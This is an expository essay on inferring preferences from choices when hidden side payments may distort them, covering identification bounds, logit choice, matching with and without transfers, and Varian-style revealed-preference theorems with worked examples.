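# Identifying human preferences from choice data when side payments may be hidden

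## Choices, preferences and payments the observer does not see

Revealed preference means inferring what people want from what they choose. If a tenant takes flat A when she could have had flat B, the observer concludes that she prefers A. Economists use this inference to estimate demand and compare policies, and engineers use a version of it to train AI systems on human comparisons. The inference goes wrong when somebody has paid, refunded or promised the chooser something and the observer sees only the choice. The tenant may have taken the flat she likes less because the landlord secretly offered her a rebate. What the observer can still learn depends on what else he knows about the payments. It also depends on whether he wants to know which flat she likes better or which one she takes on the terms offered, since these may differ.

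### Reading preferences off choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. They use the method to derive a preference ordering from observed choices and to check whether the choices fit any such ordering. The simplest rule counts X as at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Under the accompanying consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who chooses X when Y is available should never choose Y and reject X when offered another set containing both.

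An observer can safely infer preferences from choices only if several conditions hold. The observer has to know which options were available and known to the chooser, because a tenant who never heard of flat B has revealed nothing about it. The chooser has to know what she is getting, since a student's choice of university course depends on what she believes it will lead to as well as on what she wants. If the observer combines several choices, the chooser's tastes have to stay the same across them. The observer's description of each option also has to match how the chooser sees it.

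That requirement is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but who leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. His recorded choices violate the weak axiom, since he chose tea over home on one day and home over tea on the other. But he isn't being inconsistent, because tea with a friend who has cocaine in the house is a different option from the tea he accepted before, and the observer recorded both as "tea". A hidden payment causes the same problem when the observer records "flat A" but the tenant was offered "flat A with £400 back every month".

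### A model with a hidden payment

Suppose that a person picks, from the options available to her, the option *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + t(a).

Here u(a) is her intrinsic utility, which is what the option is worth to her apart from any side payment. The side payment that comes with the option is t(a), measured in the same units. A side payment can be money or any other benefit that one party gives another for making or accepting a choice. The number t(a) is positive if she receives something, negative if she gives something up, and zero if there is no deal. The sum u(a) + t(a) is her net utility. A payment is hidden when it affects her choice but is missing from the observer's data.

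Adding the two terms assumes that a pound of refund is worth the same to the tenant whichever flat it comes with. Economists call this assumption quasi-linearity. Chiappori and Salanié (2015), in *The Econometrics of Matching Models*, a survey of how economists estimate preferences from who pairs up with whom, write a buyer's preferences this way, as the value of the product minus its price. The assumption rules out a tenant for whom £400 matters more in the more expensive flat because the rent has left her short of money. Dropping it would not help the observer, who would then have one more unknown to deal with.

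Suppose the tenant chooses flat A over flat B, with all values in hundreds of pounds a month. A may be worth 10 to her and B 7, with no payments on either side. She compares 10 with 7 and takes A. Alternatively, A may be worth only 5 to her and B 7, but the landlord of A refunds 4. She then compares 9 with 7 and still takes A. The observer records the same choice in both cases, although the tenant's ranking of the flats by intrinsic utility is reversed.

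In general, a choice of A implies only that

u(A) − u(B) ≥ t(B) − t(A).

An observer who knows nothing about the right-hand side of the inequality cannot infer anything about the left-hand side. Payments do not in themselves make a choice less informative. Only the difference between the two payments enters the inequality, so if a city refunded 4 on every flat, the tenant's choice would be as informative as before.

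People act on u + t, but u alone matters too, partly because the payment may stop. If the refund runs for a year, the tenant who values A at 5 moves out when it ends, while the tenant who values A at 10 stays. The observer may also want to know what is good for the person. A housing office deciding which kind of flat to build more of will go wrong if it counts the refunded tenant's choice as a preference for A.

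Intrinsic utility is not the same as welfare. The refund is real money, and while it lasts the tenant is better off in A with it than in B without it. People also choose partly out of concern for others, convention or moral commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to doubt that any one notion of preference can be tied closely to both choice and welfare. Subtracting t therefore removes only one of the differences between what people choose and what is good for them.

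### The case for being content with net utility

If the observer wants to forecast next month's lettings and the refunds will continue, he can use u + t without splitting it into its parts. Some economists ignore such distinctions on principle. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses a well-known defence of "mindless economics" by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that the content of an economic theory consists solely in its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. Less radical writers make the similar methodological point that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined.

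Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that the evidence available to a science tends to grow, so what nobody can observe today may be observable later. Both points seem right, and the second applies directly to hidden payments, which somebody may later disclose.

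But in one of the tenant's two possible situations she would stay if the refund ended, and in the other she would leave. Her choices are the same in both only while the payments are unchanged, so the difference matters to the observer whether or not mental states are real. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes Milton Friedman as making prediction the ultimate goal of science. Even Friedman had in mind predictions about phenomena "not yet observed", which include lettings after the refund ends. The view that net utility is enough is therefore correct only for forecasts under unchanged payments.

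Some gaps in the evidence are harmless. When economists represent someone's choices between lotteries by a utility function, infinitely many functions fit, all of them rescalings of one another, and Dietrich and List observe that it matters little which one the economist uses. In the case of the two flats, however, the flat the person appears to prefer depends on which explanation of the choice the economist adopts.

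### Identification

In econometrics, a quantity is identified if only one value of it fits the full distribution of the data under the stated assumptions. Lewbel (2018), who surveys the term's many uses in *The Identification Zoo*, asks roughly whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Manski stresses that identification problems are distinct from statistical imprecision and persist however large the sample grows. If a million tenants all take flat A, and each may have received a refund that nobody recorded, the observer still cannot tell whether they prefer flat A, just as he could not with one tenant.

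A quantity is not identified if two cases satisfy the assumptions and fit the same data but give the quantity different values. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) describes finding such a pair as the usual way to prove non-identification. The tenant who values A at 10 and the tenant who values it at 5 are one such pair.

Data that cannot identify a quantity exactly may still partially identify it, meaning they narrow it to a set of values. Suppose the observer knows that the law caps refunds at 3 and that no landlord takes secret payments from tenants, so every payment lies between 0 and 3. The tenant's choice of A then implies that u(A) − u(B) is at least −3, so she may still like B better, but not by more than 3. If the cap is 1, the bound is −1, and if refunds are impossible, she likes A at least as much as B. *Microeconometrics with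 Partial Identification* (2020), a handbook chapter on three decades of such work, claims more generally that data and credible assumptions together can reveal much about a quantity without determining its exact value.

The bounds also show how much of a conclusion comes from the assumptions. Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, so simplicity is not a good reason to set t at zero. He calls the temptation to assume more than one can defend for the sake of a definite answer "the lure of incredible certitude". In the case of the flats, the same record is compatible with either ranking without the assumption that t is zero.

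### The logit rule

So far the tenant has chosen mechanically. Real people in the same position choose differently from one another, and the same person may choose differently on different days. The standard remedy is to add to the net utility of each option a random taste term that the observer does not see. If these terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing *a* takes a simple form, the logit choice rule:

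P(a) = exp(u(a) + t(a)) / Σ exp(u(b) + t(b)),

where the sum runs over all available options *b*, and the unit of utility is the scale of the random term. With just two options this becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = (u(A) + t(A)) − (u(B) + t(B)).

For two options, this rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If d is zero, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as d grows, the probability of choosing A approaches one.

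The rule can be inverted to find d, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities. Galichon, Kominers and Weber (2018), in *The nonlinear Bernstein-Schrödinger equation in Economics*, do this for a marriage market. They calculate the systematic part of a man's utility from the number of men of his type who marry a given type of woman, relative to the number who stay single.

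Suppose that 73 per cent of tenants choose A. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so d is about 1. This fits tenants who like A better by 1 and receive no payment, but it fits equally well tenants who like B better by 2 and receive 3 for taking A. Unlimited data would identify the difference in net utility, but not how much of it comes from liking and how much from payment. In *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) define a function of the unknowns as identifiable if it takes the same value in every structure that would generate the same data, even when the unknowns themselves do not.

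The result assumes that every tenant faced the same payments. If some were offered refunds and others were not, the 73 per cent figure combines the choices of two groups, and the logarithm of the ratio may not equal the net utility difference for either group.

### Testing a theory and recovering a preference

Data are rationalizable by a theory if there are preferences under which the theory would produce them. Hidden payments can prevent an observer from correctly identifying people's preferences without changing whether the data are rationalizable.

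Suppose the tenant chooses flat A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Without payments, this cycle shows that she is not maximizing fixed intrinsic utilities, unless she is exactly indifferent among all three flats. A cycle also rules out maximization of net utility when there are hidden payments, provided each flat always comes with the same payment and she is not indifferent among the flats after payments. The observer can therefore test whether she maximizes a fixed net utility, but he cannot recover her intrinsic utilities u, because suitable hidden payments can make any intrinsic ranking fit any consistent set of choices.

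Finally, the refunds may change from one occasion to the next. Any set of choices can then be rationalized by supposing that the landlord of whichever flat she took offered her a large enough refund, so the choices can no longer fail the consistency test either. Hal Varian's theorems on a consumer with one unobserved good make this contrast exact. Even when choices pass a consistency test perfectly, the preference behind them can remain unknown.

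### Choices that take two people

In two-sided matching, members of one group pair up with members of another, as in hiring or marriage. Here, each has at most one partner. Since both sides must agree, it is harder to infer preferences from a match than from a purchase. Adam may be with Dora because he likes her best, because Clara turned him down, or because Dora offered him something to make up for not being with Clara.

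Economists use the notion of stability to say which matches will last. Two people are a blocking pair if they would both rather be with each other than with their present partners. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be single. Payments between partners can change whom people would rather be with, so which matching of the following two couples is stable depends on whether payments are allowed. The numbers are intrinsic utilities, with being single worth 0. A pair's joint surplus is the sum of what the two partners gain from the match before any payment between them.

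| Pair | Worth to him | Worth to her | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Clara | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Adam and Dora | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben and Clara | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben and Dora | 1 | 1 | 2 |

**Non-transferable utility (NTU)** is the assumption that partners cannot pay each other. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley studied this case in 1962, and it suits the allocation of pupils to state schools, where payments are ruled out. Each person gets the number in the table. The only stable matching pairs Adam with Clara and Ben with Dora. Adam and Clara like each other best, so they would block any matching that kept them apart. Ben and Dora then get 1 each from marrying each other, which is better than being single.

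**Transferable utility (TU)** is the assumption that partners can pass utility to each other one for one and without limit. If Dora transfers 2 to Adam, and Ben transfers 2 to Clara, then Adam and Clara each have a net utility of 6. As a couple, Adam and Clara would have only 10 to divide, so they no longer block the matching. Dora and Ben are left with 3 each, but as a couple they would have only 2 to divide. The stable matching has switched to Adam with Dora and Ben with Clara.

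The general condition has a compact form. Write n(i) for the net utility of person i and s(i, j) for the joint surplus of i and j. Stability under TU requires that

n(i) + n(j) ≥ s(i, j) for every possible pair, with equality for actual partners,

and that nobody falls below the value of being single. If the sum fell short for some pair, those two could leave their partners and split the difference. Chiappori and Salanié set out the main theorem of this case, that a matching is stable under TU, for some division of the gains, exactly when it makes the total surplus as large as possible. In the example the totals are 18 for the new matching and 12 for the old one, so Adam and Clara cannot stay together however the couples divide their gains.

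Under **imperfectly transferable utility (ITU)**, the intermediate case, payments are possible but some of their value is lost or their size is limited. Galichon and colleagues give the example of spouses who pay in favours, where the utility one gives up may differ from the utility the other gains. Suppose half of every payment is lost. Dora can still keep Adam, but to bring him up to the 5 he would have with Clara she must now give up 2, which leaves her 3. Ben has to do the same for Clara, so the TU matching survives with larger payments. If four-fifths is lost, Dora would have to give up 5 and keep nothing. She would do better with Ben, where she gets 1, so Adam goes back to Clara. Capping each payment at 0.5 has the same effect even if nothing is lost, because Adam would then get at most 4.5 with Dora.

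Under imperfectly transferable utility (ITU), a couple has no fixed sum to divide. Chiappori and Salanié replace the joint surplus with a function giving the most that one partner can have when the other receives a given amount, and stable matchings are no longer equivalent to those that maximize the total surplus. A single model can still cover all three assumptions. In one that Galichon and colleagues describe, a parameter measures how easily utility passes between partners. The model becomes one of transferable utility (TU) as the parameter grows without limit, and one of nontransferable utility (NTU) as it falls to zero.

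Employment records often include the wage, which is the main payment. Payments between spouses mostly take the form of how they divide household spending, which data sets typically do not record, as Chiappori and Salanié point out. They also explain that the observed matches alone cannot settle whether TU or NTU applies, because any matching that some preferences would produce under TU could also have arisen from some preferences under NTU. An observer who assumes the wrong rule can be badly misled. If he sees Adam with Dora and Ben with Clara and assumes that payments are impossible, he will infer that either Adam likes Dora at least as much as Clara or Clara likes Ben at least as much as Adam, when both are false.

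## One chooser and one unobserved good

Unlike the tenant, who had only a few flats to choose from, a shopper divides her money among several goods. Economists have studied hidden influences more exactly in the shopper's case because they know which sets of purchases a fixed preference could have produced. The discouraging main result is that if one good is missing from the data and nothing limits what she spends on it, her recorded purchases rule out almost nothing. Only part of this carries over to side payments, which need their own proof.

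### Purchases that contradict each other

An observer records the prices a shopper faced on several trips and the bundle of goods she bought on each. Write p(i) for the prices on trip i, x(i) for the bundle, and p(i)·x(j) for what bundle j would have cost on trip i. If

p(i)·x(i) ≥ p(i)·x(j),

she could have had bundle j for no more than she spent, so her purchase reveals that she likes bundle i at least as much. If bundle j would have been strictly cheaper, she likes bundle i strictly better, since otherwise she could have taken bundle j and spent the change on a little more of something. These comparisons form chains. If she reveals a preference for bundle 1 over bundle 2 and for bundle 2 over bundle 3, she also prefers bundle 1 to bundle 3.

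The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is the condition that no chain contradicts itself. If a chain leads from bundle i to bundle j, then bundle i must not have been strictly cheaper than bundle j on the trip when she bought j. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, restate Afriat's theorem, by which purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes them. There is an equivalent test. It asks whether each trip can have a utility level U(i) and a positive number λ(i), the worth of an extra pound on that trip, such that

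U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) p(j)·(x(i) − x(j)) for every pair of trips.

The unknowns enter these inequalities linearly, so a computer can check them quickly.

### Varian's theorems

Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, asked what GARP can still rule out when the shopper also buys a good that the observer sees only in part. In his example, two visible goods have prices (1, 2) on trip 1, and she buys the quantities (1, 2). On trip 2 the prices are (2, 1) and she buys (2, 1). On each trip she spends 5 on these goods, when the other trip's bundle would have cost 4. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

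Now suppose she also bought a third good, 1 unit on trip 1 and 2 units on trip 2, at unrecorded prices q(1) and q(2). On trip 2 she spent 5 + 2q(2), and everything she bought on trip 1 would have cost 4 + q(2), which is less whatever q(2) is, so her choice still shows that she preferred bundle 2. On trip 1 she spent 5 + q(1), and bundle 2 would have cost 4 + 2q(1). If q(1) is above 1, bundle 2 cost more than she spent, so the contradiction disappears because buying bundle 1 no longer shows that she preferred it to bundle 2.

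She bought one unit on trip 1, so the hidden outlay must exceed 1, compared with a visible outlay of 5. Varian states the requirement as "at least 1", but at exactly 1 both bundles would have cost 6 on trip 1, which is still a violation under his definition of GARP.

Theorem 1 covers any number of trips on which the observer sees the quantity of the missing good but not its price. The proof sets that price so high on each trip that any difference in the good's quantity outweighs every difference in the cost of the visible goods. Varian says that the missing expenditure "swamps" the comparison. On each trip the shopper could then have afforded all the bundles with less of the missing good and none of the bundles with more. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred only to bundles with less of that good, so the revealed preferences cannot form a cycle, whatever she bought of the visible goods.

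The exception is when she bought the same quantity of the missing good on two trips. The good then adds the same amount to the cost of both bundles at any price, so it cancels. Her visible purchases must therefore satisfy GARP among trips with the same quantity of that good. If the quantity differs on every trip, GARP rules out no pattern of visible purchases.

Theorem 2 covers the reverse case, in which the observer sees the price of the missing good but not its quantity. Some set of quantities for that good always makes the data satisfy GARP. Varian adds that the construction works with the trips in any order, so any preference ordering over them fits the data. That ordering ranks complete bundles, including the unseen good.

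The theorem is true, but Varian's proof is wrong. He chose the missing quantities one after another, each large enough for the shopper to prefer that trip's bundle to the one before, and concluded that GARP must hold. Van Bruggen (2016) points out in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* that the shopper may also reveal a preference for the earlier bundle over the later one. His counterexample to the proof has three trips and a single visible good.

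| Trip | Price of visible good | Quantity of visible good | Price of missing good | Missing quantity by Varian's rule | Missing quantity by van Bruggen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 14 |

With the quantities from Varian's rule, she spends 20 on trip 3, when trip 2's bundle would have cost 19, and 34 on trip 2, when trip 3's bundle would have cost 30. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so GARP fails. In his new proof, van Bruggen makes each missing quantity so large that the money spent on any earlier trip could not have bought the bundle containing it. The last column applies his rule to the same trips. She now spends 17 on trip 1, when the later bundles would have cost 18 and 24, and 33 on trip 2, when trip 3's bundle would have cost 34. Revealed preferences can run only from later trips to earlier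 ones, so they cannot form a cycle.

**Theorem 3** limits the missing expenditure. Suppose the observer sees the quantities z(i) of the missing good and knows that she spent at most e(i) on it on trip i. The data are then consistent with utility maximization exactly when there are positive numbers U, λ and d that satisfy

U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) p(j)·(x(i) − x(j)) + d(j)(z(i) − z(j)) and d(j) z(j) ≤ λ(j) e(j).

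These are Afriat's inequalities with a term for the missing good, whose price is d(j)/λ(j). In the example, the contradiction returns if the limit is below 1. Varian suggests measuring how serious a violation is by the smallest limit that makes the inequalities solvable. This limit shows how much hidden spending the observer would have to assume to keep treating the shopper as consistent.

### From a missing good to a side payment

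Like the missing good, a side payment affects what the person chooses and does not appear in the data. But Varian's shopper buys the missing good with her own money, at a price that doesn't depend on what else is in her basket. The landlord's refund gives the tenant £400 a month more to spend on everything else only if she takes flat A. No single price for a missing good has that effect. Money that she receives whatever she chooses would be ordinary income, and GARP allows for changes in income because it compares the cost of each bundle with what she actually spent.

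So Varian's theorems, as stated, do not apply to refunds. But the corresponding results for choices from a list of options are easy to prove directly, and they depend on whether the payment for an option can change from one occasion to the next.

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. If payments may vary with the menu, as the tenant's refunds did from one occasion to the next, any choices are consistent with any intrinsic ranking u. Let R be the difference in u between the best option and the worst. If on each occasion somebody paid the chooser slightly more than R for the option she took, and would have paid nothing for the others, then the option she took had the highest net utility each time.

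If each option instead carries the same payment on every menu, her choices look consistent, and with enough menus we can infer from them how she ranks the options by net utility, v(a) = u(a) + t(a). Her choices would fit any u if the payments were t(a) = v(a) − u(a) + K, where K is a constant large enough to keep every payment positive. A consistent record is therefore no evidence that nobody paid, because a landlord's standing offer would also produce one.

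### What a limit on payments buys

Suppose now that every payment lies between 0 and B, and that the observer knows option *a* cost the chooser c more than option *b*, for example because the advertised rent was higher. If she takes *a*, then u(a) + t(a) − c ≥ u(b) + t(b), and therefore

u(a) − u(b) ≥ c − (t(a) − t(b)) ≥ c − B.

The last step assumes the worst case, in which *a* carries the full payment B and *b* carries none. The observer cannot rule this out, so c − B is the best lower bound he can give. He can infer that she likes *a* better only if the cost exceeds B. For example, if refunds are capped at £300, a tenant who pays £200 more in rent for flat A may still like flat B better by up to £100. If she pays £400 more, she likes flat A better by at least £100.

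Refusals give an upper bound. If she turns *a* down when it costs c′ more, then u(a) − u(b) is at most c′ + B. Suppose the observer could see her choice at every possible rent, and she took flat A when it cost up to 5 more than flat B but refused it above that. He would know that she values flat A between 2 and 8 more than flat B, and no further variation in rents would narrow that range. If he also knew that only flat A's landlord ever paid refunds, the range would shrink to between 2 and 5.

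A limit B on the hidden side payment also makes the theory testable again. Suppose a tenant chooses one flat over another when it costs 4 more, but refuses it when it costs 1 more. She seems to contradict herself. Her choices imply that the first flat is worth at least 4 − B and at most 1 + B more to her than the second. Both can hold only if B is at least 1.5, and this minimum plays the same role as Varian's measure of a violation.

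What the observer can infer from several choices together also depends on whether refunds stay the same across menus. Suppose the cap is 3, and the tenant takes A over B at an extra cost of 2 and B over C at an extra cost of 2. Neither choice alone reveals a ranking, because each allows a utility difference as low as −1. If every flat always carries the same refund, the refund on B cancels when the two inequalities are added, and u(A) − u(C) is at least 4 − 3 = 1. The observer can then infer that she prefers A to C without having seen her choose between them. If refunds can change between the two occasions, the lower bound is 4 − 6 = −2, and the ranking of A and C stays open.

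### Separable preferences

Varian avoids his negative result by assuming that preferences are separable, meaning that the shopper's ranking of the visible goods does not depend on what else she has. Her utility then takes the form U(v(x), z), and GARP has to hold for the visible goods alone. As Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) explain in *Revealed price preference*, this assumption is convenient because however much the shopper spends on groceries, she will choose the groceries that v ranks highest for that amount. The test therefore remains valid however her wealth and the prices of everything else change between trips.

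Economists widely assume separability, for example when they study groceries apart from savings and leisure. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, observes that they almost never test this assumption. He proves that deciding whether a data set fits separable preferences is NP-complete, even with only nine goods. Computer scientists generally regard NP-complete problems as intractable for large inputs. Varian concludes that the usual tests of consistency actually test whether the visible goods are separable from the rest, and provide little evidence about maximization itself.

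Separability does not solve the problem of side payments, however. In the model u + t, the payment is fully separable from the option because the two add up, yet the tenant's choice of flat still does not reveal her ranking. The assumption works for groceries because, once a shopper has set her grocery budget, swapping one basket for another of the same cost changes nothing else in her life. But when the tenant swaps flat A for flat B, she also loses the refund.

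Recording more goods leaves less unseen, which might remove the need for the assumption, but it also makes GARP easier to satisfy. Crawford and Tian measure this effect by the share of all possible purchases that satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is about 82 per cent for two goods and about 95 per cent for three. They prove that for a fixed number of trips the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within limits and continue to differ across goods. Passing the test on hundreds of goods is therefore very weak evidence that a shopper maximizes anything.

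### Prices that go missing some of the time

Missing prices are less of a problem when the observer sees some of them. Supermarket scanner data typically include a price only when the shopper buys the product. Crawford and Polisson (2016), in *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices*, describe a British shopper who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days, and for whom 98.4 per cent of the daily prices are missing. They treat every missing price as an unknown and ask whether any positive values would make the data satisfy GARP. This test also reduces to a set of linear inequalities.

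Data can fail the test whatever the missing prices were. In one of their examples, with three goods and five trips, a third of the prices are missing. On two of the trips the shopper buys some of each of the first two goods but none of the third. On one of these she buys quantities (5, 2) for 33, when (2, 5) would have cost 30. On the other she buys (2, 5) for 28, when (5, 2) would have cost the same. Together these choices violate GARP. The price of the third good is unknown on both trips, but it doesn't affect any of these costs because neither bundle includes that good.

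Other researchers fill the gaps with estimates. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) replaces each missing price with a random draw from the prices recorded for the same item, then averages the household's consistency score over repeated draws. This is reasonable if the missing prices resemble the recorded ones. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) instead leaves the missing prices unknown, and notes that without further restrictions one can always explain why somebody did not buy a product by assuming its price was too high.

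Scanner data lack a good's price when the shopper doesn't buy it, whereas a secret refund goes unrecorded when somebody pays it. Crawford and Polisson note that if the price of a good the shopper does buy never appears in the data, any behaviour fits, as in Varian's Theorem 1. Their approach can help with side payments if the observer knows of some occasions when nobody paid one, because he can compare the choices made on those occasions as if there were no hidden payments. Estimating the missing refunds from the few that were disclosed would be much riskier, because there is no reason to expect those few to be typical.

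One could also treat the refund as an error in the recorded price. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) shows that data with errors in prices and quantities can still refute utility maximization if the errors satisfy a centering condition. One version of this condition requires the errors to cancel out in the average budget. Clerical mistakes might do so, but the condition is hard to defend for refunds because they all push the true price below the recorded one.

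### Preferences over prices

Deb and colleagues avoid assuming separability by comparing prices instead of bundles. If what a shopper bought at one set of prices would have cost less at another, she must be better off at the second, because she could buy the same things there and have money left over. Their Generalized Axiom of Price Preference (GAPP) requires that these comparisons never form a cycle. Purchases satisfy GAPP exactly when the shopper maximizes some function U(x, −e), where e is what the bundle x costs her. Quasi-linear utility is a special case.

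Data can pass one test and fail the other. In an example from Deb and colleagues, a shopper buys (4, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 1) at prices (1, 2). Her choices satisfy GARP because she could not have afforded the first bundle with her second budget, so the two purchases cannot contradict each other. The first bundle cost her 8 but would have cost 4 at the second prices, and the second cost her 2 but would have cost 1 at the first prices. Her purchases therefore imply that each set of prices is better for her than the other, which violates GAPP.

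This answers Varian well when the missing goods are ordinary ones. The observer needs only a reason to believe that the shopper's wealth and the prices of other goods stayed fairly stable, not a record of what else she buys. Deb and colleagues found support for the model in household spending data from Canada and the United Kingdom. They also estimated bounds on the share of households that a price change had made better or worse off, and these bounds were almost always less than ten percentage points apart.

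The method fails, though, if the shopper secretly gets a refund, because e must be what she actually paid. The observer then overstates what she gave up for the bundle and may get his comparisons between prices backwards.

### Choosers who care what they disclose

People can also have an unrecorded motive that has nothing to do with money. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, imagine Alice, who likes political blog *a* best but knows somebody is monitoring what she reads. She may pick blog *b* because she wants the observer to think she prefers it. Each choice gives her both a blog and a disclosure that she ranks that blog above all the others on the menu.

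Cummings and colleagues assume that Alice always prefers to disclose less, and that her ranking of the blogs themselves does not depend on what she discloses (separability). Even under these assumptions, any choices are consistent with any ranking of the blogs, for much the same reason as with payments that vary with the menu. Choosing *a* over *b* discloses something different from choosing *a* over both *b* and *c*, so the observer can always attribute her choice to what it would disclose. Separability does not help here either, because the disclosure comes with the choice. The result also holds if Alice believes that the observer knows she is guarding her privacy, or if she takes such reasoning any number of steps further.

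To get a testable theory, Cummings and colleagues assume that each disclosed comparison lowers Alice's utility by a fixed amount. Choosing x from a menu then gives her u(x) minus the sum of v(x, y) over all the other options y, where v(x, y) is the loss from disclosing that she ranks x above y. Suppose adding blog y to a menu makes her switch from z to x. The only new losses come from disclosures about y, so v(z, y) must be greater than v(x, y). If adding y to other menus makes her switch from w to z and from x to w, then v(w, y) is greater than v(z, y), and v(x, y) is greater than v(w, y). These inequalities form a cycle, so no values of v can explain her choices. A complete test of the additive theory is impractically large, so looking for such cycles is more practical.

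The additive theory can rule out a ranking only if the menus differ in size. If every menu has two options, as when people compare an AI system's answers in pairs, any choices again fit any ranking. The cost v(y, x) matters only when she chooses between x and y, so the observer can assume it is large enough to explain why she did not take y.

An observer can deal with Alice's concern by watching her without her knowledge, and Cummings and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies and government agencies are reluctant to discuss their monitoring. Secret observation doesn't solve the problem of a refund, which the tenant receives whether or not anyone is watching. But somebody has to pay the refund, and the observer can use what that person can afford, or could gain from the deal, to help set B. It is much harder to estimate how much Alice would give up to keep her politics private.

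## What a table of matches reveals when nobody reports preferences or payments

A match is harder to interpret than a purchase because the observer cannot tell who turned whom down. Echenique, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Stable and Extremal Stable Matchings*, give the example of Catherine, who may be with Jules because she likes him best or because Jim prefers his own partner to her.

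If an observer sees only who is matched with whom, but assumes that similar people have the same tastes, he can sometimes rule out that partners were free to pay each other without limit, but he can never confirm that they were.

### Evidence from more than one match

A single list of couples fits any theory of matching, because everyone on it may like their present partner best. Nobody would then want to leave, so the matching would be stable whether or not payments are possible. To learn anything, the observer needs several matches that the same preferences have to explain.

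An observer might see the same group of people pair up repeatedly. Federico Echenique studied this case in *What Matchings Can Be Stable?* (2008). In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, Salman, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) credit his paper with the first testable implications of matching theory. Suppose two couples exchange partners from one year to the next, payments are impossible, and nobody's preferences have changed. Both arrangements can be stable only if both men and neither woman preferred their new partners, or both women and neither man did. If a man and a woman who ended up together had both wanted the change, they would have left their partners a year earlier.

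Marriage statistics rarely follow the same people through several marriages, but they often count couples by type. A type is a group of people who look alike to the observer, such as men of a certain age and education. Echenique and colleagues assume that all members of a type rank the types of the opposite sex in the same strict order, and that everyone else regards the members as interchangeable. They also leave out single people. The data are then a table with a row for each type of man, a column for each type of woman, and the number of couples in each cell.

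A table of matches is stable without payments if no man and woman each prefer the other's type to their own spouse's type, since such a pair would leave their spouses for each other. Whether the table is stable under given preferences depends only on which cells are zero, so a cell with one couple restricts preferences exactly as much as a cell with ninety.

### Preferences around a cycle

Echenique and colleagues use this table as their main example:

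| | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| M2 | 0 | 22 | 41 |
| M3 | 13 | 91 | 0 |

In the four cells that pair M1 and M3 men with W1 and W2 women, M1 men have wives of both types. Their ranking is strict, so they prefer one type to the other. Suppose they prefer W1 women and there are no payments. The nine M1 men with W2 wives would then rather have W1 wives. Thirteen W1 women have M3 husbands and would leave them for these M1 men if they preferred M1 men, so W1 women prefer M3 men to M1 men.

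By the same reasoning, the eleven W1 women with M1 husbands would rather have an M3 husband, so the M3 men with W2 wives must prefer W2 women to W1 women. The M3 men with W1 wives would therefore rather have a W2 wife, so the W2 women with M1 husbands must prefer M1 men to M3 men. In the cycle M1, W1, M3, W2 and back to M1, each type prefers the one after it to the one before it.

If we suppose instead that M1 men prefer W2 women, all four preferences are reversed. The preferences must therefore point in one direction around the square, but we cannot tell which from the table. Even an observer who knows that nobody paid can learn only how the four rankings depend on each other, not what any of them is.

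The general result uses a graph with a dot on every nonzero cell and a line between any two dots in the same row or column. A minimal cycle is a closed route along these lines with no shortcuts, so it turns a corner at every dot. The square above is a minimal cycle, and so is the square formed by M1 and M2 men and W2 and W3 women. Three nonzero cells in one row do not form a minimal cycle. Two cycles are connected if they share a dot or if a route along the lines leads from one to the other.

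Echenique and colleagues prove that a table fits stable matching without payments if and only if no two distinct minimal cycles are connected. Their example fails this condition because both squares contain the cell for M1 men with W2 wives. We can see why this shared cell rules out stable matching without payments by asking where M1 men rank W2 women.

- If they rank W2 women last, the rule for each square implies that M3 men prefer W2 women to W1 women, and that M2 men prefer W2 women to W3 women. W2 women have husbands of both these types. If they prefer M2 men, those with M3 husbands will leave with M2 men who have W3 wives. If they prefer M3 men, those with M2 husbands will leave with M3 men who have W1 wives.
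- If they rank W2 women first, the same conflict arises with the sexes reversed. W1 and W3 women both prefer M1 men to their other husbands, and M1 men have wives of both types, so some of them will leave for the type they like better.
- If they rank W2 women between the other two, some M1 men have a wife they like less than W2 women. When that wife is a W3 woman, the first square implies that W2 women prefer M1 men to M3 men, so these M1 men will leave with W2 women who have M3 husbands. When she is a W1 woman, they will leave with W2 women who have M2 husbands.

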